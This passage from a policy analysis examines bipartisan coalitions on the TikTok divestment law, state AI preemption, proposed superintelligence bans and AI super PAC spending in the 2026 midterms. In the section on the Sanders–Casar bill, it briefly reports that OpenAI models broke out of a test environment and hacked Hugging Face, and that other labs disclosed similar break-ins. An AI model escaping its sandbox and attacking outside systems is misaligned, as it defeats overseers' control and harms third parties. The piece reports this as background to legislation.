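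Courts have since given app developers part of what that bill would have given them. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple, and in April 2025 a federal judge in that case ordered Apple to let American apps link to other ways of paying. Spotify added such links within days.

The broader bill appears to have stayed in the Judiciary Committee, although Grassley chairs the committee. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027. With the Democrats' larger majority, a new version would need only four Republican votes to end debate, compared with ten in 2022. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, sponsored the 2021 House bill that would have limited acquisitions by the largest platforms.

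But Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1, and he will again decide whether to hold a vote. Trump could also veto the bill. Lau and colleagues list the technology issues on which Democrats have promised investigations and oversight. The list includes AI companies, chips, data centers and surveillance, but not antitrust.

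## The TikTok divestment law and its suspension

Chuck Schumer never scheduled a vote on the antitrust bills, but in April 2024 the Senate passed a law against one large platform, TikTok, seven weeks after its sponsors introduced it in the House. The law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the US market. Unlike the other coalitions, the alliance behind this law united the centers of both parties, on grounds of national security. Many of its best-known opponents came from the left and right wings of the parties. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020, returned to the presidency the day after the deadline and suspended enforcement for a year.

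### Two fears about a Chinese owner

TikTok uses an algorithm to select the short videos each user sees. ByteDance developed the algorithm and maintains it in China, where the law requires companies to assist with intelligence work and give the government access to their data, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

American officials feared that China would collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. If a user lets the app read their phone's contacts, the company can also get the names, photos and job titles of people who have never used TikTok. Chinese intelligence could use such records to blackmail federal employees or spy on companies.

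They also feared that the Chinese government would secretly make ByteDance promote some videos and bury others. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who led the campaign for the law, told The New York Times that propaganda worried him more than surveillance (Chander 2026, *How to Make Sense of Trump's TikTok Deal*). Gallagher later said the bill had been largely "dead" until people began noticing antisemitic videos on the app after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

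The public evidence for both fears was mostly about what China could do rather than what it had done. Supporters of the law thought waiting for proof would be reckless, since users would have trouble detecting either kind of interference.

### What the statute required

The law barred other companies from helping to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States, but it did not make using the app illegal. Apple and Google would have to remove it from their app stores, and companies such as Oracle would have to stop hosting it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, so an app store that let a million people download TikTok could owe $5 billion.

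These prohibitions would begin on January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". A sale qualified only if the president determined that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

As the law firm Pillsbury explains, the president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was significant progress toward a sale and that binding legal agreements were in place.

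### The votes in Congress

On March 13, 2024, the House passed the TikTok divestment bill 352 to 65, with Republicans voting 197 to 15 in favor and Democrats 155 to 50. Its first sponsors included the conservative Chip Roy of Texas and national security Democrats such as Seth Moulton and Mikie Sherrill (LegiPlex, 2024), so its support extended well beyond the center.

Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right voted against the bill, as did Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left. Massie objected that the president could use it against other apps and websites, and Ocasio-Cortez objected that the House had rushed it. Some opponents were closer to the center, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee and a defender of Section 702 surveillance. He said that shutting down media platforms was what America's adversaries did.

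The opponents also formed a small left-right coalition. In December 2024, Edward Markey, Ro Khanna and Rand Paul jointly asked the Supreme Court to strike down the law. Free Press, which had coordinated the net neutrality campaign, joined other free-speech groups in opposing the law, according to Free Press's *The U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Legitimate Free-Speech Concerns*.

House leaders attached a revised TikTok bill, which gave ByteDance more time to sell, to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. A separate bill might have taken the Senate much longer. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18 on April 23, and President Biden signed it the next day. The vote is a poor measure of support for the TikTok law. Josh Hawley and Marco Rubio, two of TikTok's strongest critics, voted against the package, and Bernie Sanders opposed it over military aid to Israel.

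### The Supreme Court's decision

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it.

The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, then asked whether the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. They decided that the law passed this test because it served to keep Americans' data from China. China might never have used TikTok to get the data, but the justices said courts should give weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

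The Court did not decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda could justify the law, because it concluded that Congress would have acted on the data problem alone. That conclusion is debatable, given what Gallagher said about his own priorities and about how the bill came back. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" and he was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's argument about manipulation.

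### Trump's reversal

In August 2020 Trump issued one order prohibiting transactions with ByteDance and another requiring it to sell TikTok's American business. Courts blocked the first because it went beyond his emergency powers. The Biden administration then negotiated with ByteDance over safeguards that would have let it keep TikTok, but decided they were inadequate.

Trump came out against a ban on March 7, 2024, the day a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0. He said that getting rid of TikTok would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people. Facebook's owner, Meta, stood to gain customers from a ban, which made it a potential "bootlegger" in Yandle's sense. Trump had also recently met Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose trading firm, Susquehanna, owned a large stake in ByteDance, but Trump said they had not discussed TikTok.

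House Republicans ignored him. Six days after he announced his opposition, 93 percent of those who voted supported the bill.

After winning the election, Trump asked the Supreme Court to delay the law. Biden had one day left in office when it took effect and said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut itself down late on January 18 and returned the next day, after Trump promised not to punish the companies that kept it running.

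| Order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

The law allowed only one extension. The first order came after the deadline, when ByteDance had no binding agreement to sell. According to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026), Trump also told his attorney general, Pam Bondi, not to enforce the law, and the Justice Department announced no investigations, although the law required them.

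Presidents have wide discretion over which violations to prosecute. But Bondi went further and told Apple, Google and other companies in writing that they had not broken the law and that the government was permanently giving up any claims against them. She argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional powers over national security and foreign affairs. Congress had passed the law on national security grounds, though, and the Supreme Court had just upheld it. If Bondi were right, a president could cancel almost any law on foreign threats by disagreeing with Congress about the threat.

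### Who controls the algorithm

On January 22, 2026, ByteDance transferred control of the American app to a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. Eight other investors together own about 35 percent. The eight include Susquehanna, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*.

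In September 2025 Trump formally determined that the planned sale was a qualified divestiture. TikTok says the new company will retrain the algorithm on American users' data and Oracle will check the source code. American investors control the rules for removing videos. These changes address both fears to some extent. ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train the algorithm. Retraining it in the United States would remove one reason for sending the data, if the company does what it promised.

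However, two shareholders in competing companies alleged in a March 2026 lawsuit that ByteDance still owns the original algorithm. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they also allege that ByteDance has a seat on the venture's board and continues to run TikTok's online shopping and marketing. They further allege that the American and global businesses share software and staff, and that ByteDance still receives combined data about American users.

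The new owners have disclosed too little for outsiders to check all of this, but even the public description seems to conflict with the law's ban on "any cooperation" over the algorithm. The American app also has to work with the global one so that Americans can see foreign videos, which presumably requires some continuing relationship.

The deal probably reduces the risks, but it keeps some ties that Congress specifically wanted to end. Its defenders can reasonably argue from the law's purpose that Congress left the decision to the president, and that American control with some remaining ties is safer than Chinese ownership. That doesn't answer the objection about the law's text. Oracle's inspection of the code also resembles the safeguards that ByteDance offered the Biden administration, which officials had judged insufficient. The change of ownership is the main improvement, but the deal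 still has some features of a weaker substitute.

The government has since treated TikTok's separation from ByteDance as complete. In July 2026 its lawyers said that another law, which bans TikTok on federal devices, no longer applied. That law covers apps from any company ByteDance owns, and Masnick, Bode and Gellis object in *Bytedance stories* that ByteDance still owns nearly a fifth of the company behind TikTok.

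### How Republicans in Congress responded

A few Republicans objected at first. On January 19, 2025, Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who had both voted for the aid package, said there was no legal basis for an extension and praised companies that had cut off TikTok. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he expected the law to be enforced. But Congress never voted to make Trump enforce it, and he issued four more orders.

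When the deal closed, John Moolenaar of Michigan, who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the House committee on China, asked whether China could still influence the algorithm and whether Americans' data was secure (The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*). Markey, who had opposed the ban, wanted an investigation because the White House had released almost no details.

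AsiaOne's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* reported that Moolenaar's committee had scheduled TikTok's American security chief to testify on September 15, 2026. The company then withdrew. According to Kommersant's *The Information*, it has now agreed to a public roundtable on December 15, nearly 11 months after the sale.

The coalition partly survived the change of president. Some Republicans still raise the concerns that led them to support the law, but they have questioned TikTok more often than they have questioned Trump. Defying him had been easier in March 2024, because he was only a candidate, nearly all of their colleagues were voting the same way, and the bill targeted a Chinese company. After January 2025, insisting on the law would have meant accusing their own president of breaking it, to take away an app that many of their constituents used.

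### Support for a ban fell before Trump changed his mind

Those constituents were not demanding enforcement either. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans four times whether they would support a government ban on TikTok. The party columns include people who lean toward each party.

| Survey | All adults in favor | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 60% | 43% |
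| September–October 2023 | 38% | 50% | 29% |
| July–August 2024 | 32% | 42% | 24% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 39% | 30% |

Nearly half of the 21-point fall in Republican support for a TikTok ban happened before Trump came out against one, so that part can't have been a response to him. The first survey took place in the week that TikTok's chief executive testified before a hostile House committee, and the news coverage may have temporarily raised support.

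Republican support fell another eight points between the second and third surveys, when Trump announced his opposition. But Democratic support fell five points over the same period, even though Biden had signed the law. If both parties were reacting to the same events, Trump's influence may explain only about three points of the Republican decline.

The last survey fits the research on voters following leaders somewhat better. After Trump suspended the law, Republican support for a ban fell slightly and Democratic support rose six points. But the changes are small, and Pew asked about a ban, while the law also let ByteDance sell TikTok instead. Someone could support a sale and still oppose a ban.

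Many people have no firm opinion. A third of Pew's respondents were unsure in 2025. That September, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 51 percent of registered voters wanted Trump to enforce the Court's decision and ban TikTok. The pollster told respondents that no American buyer had been found, which probably increased support. Only 15 percent were following the story very closely.

### A law that only the president could enforce

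The Justice Department enforces the TikTok law, and the president decides which sales qualify. Congress did not let states or competitors sue the app stores, so once Trump refused to enforce the law, nobody else could. In the antitrust cases against Google, by contrast, state attorneys general had their own lawsuits.

The law still had some effect without enforcement. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until February 13, 2025, more than three weeks after Trump's first order. They had reason to be cautious, because the government usually has five years to seek civil penalties, and a later president might not honor Trump's promise not to enforce the law. ByteDance also gave up majority ownership after resisting for years.

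But Trump could now use the threat of a ban as he liked, deciding how long ByteDance had to negotiate and which buyers to accept. JD Vance, by then vice president, put the price at $14 billion, although Chander notes that TikTok reportedly had American revenue of about $16 billion in 2023. The shareholders allege in their lawsuit that Trump turned down a legally compliant bid worth $6 billion more because those bidders had not supported him financially. No court has ruled on that claim.

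The shareholders may have trouble getting a ruling on whether the extensions and the sale were legal, because they have to show that the government's conduct harmed them personally. They say the deal reduced the value of their stock in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a former ByteDance employee who joined the suit says he lost his job because of it. The Justice Department argues that the plaintiffs missed a 90-day deadline and that these injuries don't give them a right to sue. In July 2026 the appeals court in Washington left those objections for the judges who will hear the full case, and by mid-November it had not decided whether the extensions or the sale were legal.

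## The coalition to ban superintelligence, 2025–2026

The coalition against superintelligence took shape in October 2025, and by early December 2026 neither chamber of Congress had voted on a ban. The TikTok bill, by comparison, went from introduction to final passage in seven weeks. People on the left and right have signed the same statements and attended the same conference. But the leading bill came from two progressives, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, while prominent Republican critics of the industry have asked for testing or presidential action.

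### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Technology companies had complained about different rules in different states, as food companies had a decade earlier. Speaker Mike Johnson defended the freeze by arguing that 50 sets of rules would be bad for national security. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called a ten-year freeze "too blunt," according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

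Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the freeze with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. She then turned against it, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove it, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

The 99 senators formed a shallow blocking coalition. Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, so the total greatly overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. The amendment also did not address superintelligence. A senator could vote for it to protect children in Tennessee or just to get the budget bill finished.

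Supporters of preemption soon tried again. Republican leaders failed to add it to the defense bill that autumn, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* points out that Trump and Cruz wanted to override the state laws although Congress had passed no federal AI law to replace them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which begins with rules for the most advanced models.

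### Two statements and a conference

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, published its superintelligence statement in October 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

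The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement described superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or what the penalty would be. This was the loosest kind of alliance because signing the statement committed nobody to a law.

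In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of new AI data centers. The bill text (Sanders's office, *AI Data Center Moratorium*) quotes the statement in support. Bannon also opposes the data centers, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). But someone could sign a statement against superintelligence without wanting to halt data center construction.

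The Pro-Human AI Declaration, also published in March 2026, repeated the call for a prohibition until scientists and the public were satisfied, and added demands for off-switches on powerful systems and legal liability for AI companies. Bannon and Rice signed again, and unions and religious groups joined them. Having organizations as well as famous people behind it made the alliance somewhat stronger than the one behind the October statement. However, a union can endorse a long list of principles without spending money on any of them, and the declaration was not a bill that Congress could vote on.

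On September 15, 2026, Sanders spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that Republicans, including Bannon, also attended. Attending was a public gesture for both men because their supporters generally dislike each other, but it did not commit either man to the other's remedy. Eight days later, Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence.

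### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. They were responding partly to a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

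The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' later release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, so AI that only equals people would no longer qualify on performance alone. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

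Both versions set a lower threshold than the October 2025 statement, which referred to outperforming all humans at nearly everything. The bill's ban is also permanent, whereas the statement's signers left open the possibility of lifting theirs. Hinton's and Bannon's signatures on the statement therefore aren't endorsements of this bill.

Besides superintelligence, the bill bans systems that show any of six "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that products already in use have one of the six, the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors' own release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI." Casar says the bill would not stop all AI and has spoken enthusiastically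 about medical breakthroughs. But Reason is probably right that a prosecutor could apply the bill to some existing models, because a system needs only one of the six traits to be banned, and companies could not even possess a banned system.

Alongside these permanent bans, the bill imposes a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally applies it to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers often estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

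operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Ergo, a model Amazon released in December 2026, uses 55 billion parameters at a time. By this estimate, Ergo would cross the threshold if Amazon trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, an amount other developers had already used. The pause could therefore affect far more than a few secret projects.

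During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

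The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president. An administration that disliked the law could understaff the department, which would keep the pause in place, or decline to prosecute violators.

People who recklessly violate certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten. The government could also force companies to dissolve, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

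### The sponsors and the Republican alternatives

Casar's original partners on the House bill included Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat. In a November interview quoted by Reason, Casar described a narrower bill as one "we could maybe even get Republican support on", which suggests that the full bill had little or no Republican support.

The bills with sponsors from both parties ask for much less.

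| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing of advanced AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A permanent ban, a pause and a new department |

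Among Republicans, Josh Hawley has come closest to Sanders's concerns. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems and the government plan for the possible arrival of superintelligence. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists two cosponsors, a Democrat from Connecticut and a Republican from Tennessee. The bill would give the government a way to find out whether a system is dangerous, but it would not ban superintelligence in advance.

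Blackburn had defended state laws, but in December 2025 she announced a plan for a single federal framework that would replace many of them while protecting the groups she had worried about in July. The plan fell far short of a ban on superintelligence, and it accepted much of what Trump wanted on preemption.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Mike Lawler of New York, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for companies, Common Dreams noted. Johnson still controlled the House floor until January. In September, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

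Bannon would go further than Hawley, but not through the Sanders–Casar bill. He prefers executive action to legislation, and he wants to exclude Chinese nationals from American AI work, which the bill does not attempt. In 2017 he called for the "deconstruction of the administrative state", so he is unlikely to embrace a new cabinet department. An executive order would need no Senate votes. The next president could revoke it, but the larger difficulty for Bannon is that Trump would have to issue it.

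Trump has taken the opposite side. The day before Sanders introduced his bill, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He seemed not to know that "superintelligence" already had a technical meaning, so his UN remark may not reflect a considered view about AI smarter than people. But he had also called AI regulation a "globalist scheme", and his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing. In June he set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release.

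Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who once worked for FreedomWorks, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards. He might have been a natural conservative partner for Sanders. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he says the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". His hesitation is more telling than an industry lobbyist's opposition would be, because he already accepts that superintelligence is dangerous.

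Progressives, meanwhile, were treating the bill as a Democratic cause. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that Sanders and Casar said it should be a priority if Democrats won Congress, and that Sanders wanted candidates to talk about it before the election. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition on a site run by the liberal organization Daily Kos, asks members of Congress to sponsor the bill. After the election, Ansari put a pause and a ban at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1."

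Casar's narrower proposal, which he called a "skinny bill", would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. A recent estimate supported his concern. On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. But Reason points out that the Sanders–Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A skinny bill would have to specify how much help from AI is too much, since programmers at every large AI company already use it.

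### The objection about China

The most common argument against a pause is that China would keep going. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead. The first country to build superintelligence might gain a lasting military and economic advantage if it could control the technology. An American pause would give China time to catch up.

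Sanders answers with a Cold War example, telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan understood he had to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, to protect humanity. The example supports negotiating with China, but it doesn't support pausing first. Reagan rejected even a mutual freeze and kept building weapons until the two governments agreed. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause American development at once and then seek an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to pausing before there is an agreement.

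Several AI executives have offered to slow down if others do. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined. Amodei made a similar comment in February. These offers commit the companies to nothing until China agrees, but they do weaken the claim that every leading American developer wants to race whatever happens.

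Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for something more limited, an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards. Steinhauser also wants Trump and Xi Jinping to reach a deal that each side can verify.

The objection is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban. The pause would stop work on systems that people can still control and that have obvious military and commercial uses. The sponsors want to ban superintelligence because they believe nobody could control it, in which case winning the race would not protect the winner. Someone who thinks engineers will solve the control problem has much more reason to fear coming second. Sanders and Trump may therefore disagree less about China than about whether the winner could control what it built.

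### What the polls asked

Republicans and Democrats have similar worries about AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In a Gallup survey that spring, 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

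Neither question mentioned superintelligence or China, and a respondent could want rules about data security without wanting to ban anything. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly in a survey it released with its October 2025 statement. Sixty-four percent of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. But the institute was campaigning for that position, and the figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. Only the second group clearly agrees with the Sanders–Casar bill.

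By November 2026 many voters were hostile to AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* found that 56 percent called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in how they voted. The question combined the two subjects, so it is impossible to know how many people were thinking about their electric bills.

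### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started one of them, Public First, which supports stricter rules. The other, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that would override state laws.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
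|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Reported spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

NDTV Profit notes that both networks promote AI and get much of their money from the technology industry. Neither was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. They disagreed most sharply over preemption, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

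Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, lost his Democratic primary for the House in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the super PACs' spending for The Intercept. About two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries went to Bores's race, according to a summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Bores said the spending had made AI a more prominent issue. In November, though, two other legislators who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress.

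Leading the Future's 41 winners overstate its success. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the cryptocurrency and AI money in competitive races backed losers. The largest general election expenditure supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Estimates of AI groups' spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

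Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans the AI super PACs supported lost. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But Republicans were losing across the country that day, including many whom no AI group had supported. Public First backed several Republicans who favored safeguards, and they also lost, so most of its winning candidates were Democrats. That left the new Congress with fewer Republicans who had campaigned with help from the pro-regulation side.

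Opposition to data centers played a clearer part in the campaign. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, used voters' unease about data centers against Republican incumbents. Communities also voted directly on data centers, though published counts of these ballot measures differ. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) cites a tally of about 45, with roughly 33 restrictive measures passing.

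Voters in those places mainly worried about electricity prices, noise and the strain on local services. A town can reject a data center without objecting to the same company building it in the next county. Sanders told the Senate on December 2 that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI. He was right that the issue had spread widely, but no state or town had voted on superintelligence.

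### Whether the companies want rules

Bannon has accused AI companies of asking for rules that would protect a cartel. Yandle's "bootleggers" wanted a law that closed their competitors, and a licensing system could similarly protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Both can afford lawyers and safety tests that a new company might not. Once the government has approved a few developers, it may also be reluctant to approve more.

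The companies have given Bannon some material. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on the day Sanders introduced his bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They said shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind less careful ones.

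A company that sincerely feared an accident could make that argument, but so could one that wanted to slow its rivals. Amodei did accept some delays without waiting for a law. Anthropic said it would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. These are small sacrifices for a company of Anthropic's size, but they restrict only Anthropic. Other companies immediately criticized his speed limit, which suggests that the industry had not agreed on a scheme to protect itself. Anthropic had also spent the year funding one side of the midterms while OpenAI's president funded the other.

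A ban would be much harder to turn to a company's advantage. It would prohibit the product the leading developers are trying to build, after they have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. The Sanders–Casar bill could also send their managers to prison and dissolve the companies. Some employees support a ban anyway, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

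Bannon's charge therefore applies much better to licensing and speed limits than to a ban. This is a problem for Sanders because his bill contains both licensing and a ban. After the pause, developers of advanced systems short of superintelligence would need the new department's permission to operate, and the largest companies would be best prepared to get it. Those companies might accept that part of the bill if Congress removed the ban. Altman and Brockman had already asked for a similar system, in which companies could pass successive capability thresholds by showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Sanders asked for the pause and the ban on the Senate floor on December 2, two days after they published that proposal.

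## What the precedents predict for a superintelligence ban

Bernie Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Judging by the eight earlier coalitions, a ban will probably fail while Donald Trump is president. Sanders and his allies on the right have a much better chance of stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws, because that takes fewer votes and less agreement.

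### Six questions about eight coalitions

Six factors help explain why some coalitions did better than others. The first three are whether a president or party leader had taken a side, whether members agreed on a remedy as well as a target, and whether supporters in both parties had money or work at stake. The other three are whether the disputed law expired regularly, so that Congress had to vote again; whether states could act without Congress; and whether the industry or a president could offer something weaker instead.

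| Coalition | Leader took a side | Shared remedy | Material stake in both parties | Recurring deadline | States could act | Weaker substitute | Lasted? | Got what it asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Untested | No |
| Surveillance reform | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Net neutrality | Yes | At first | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, captured | In some states |
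| Bailouts and the Fed | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No, dissolved | Partly |
| Food labels | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Untested | Weaker substitute |
| Right to repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some states |
| Technology antitrust | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| TikTok | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Weaker substitute |

"Untested" means that the main fight began and ended under one president. A few of the other answers are close calls. State attorneys general could sue Google without Congress, for example, but the antitrust coalition wanted new laws. The TikTok alliance united the centers of the parties, so it is better evidence of what happens to a law after it passes than of how left and right work together.

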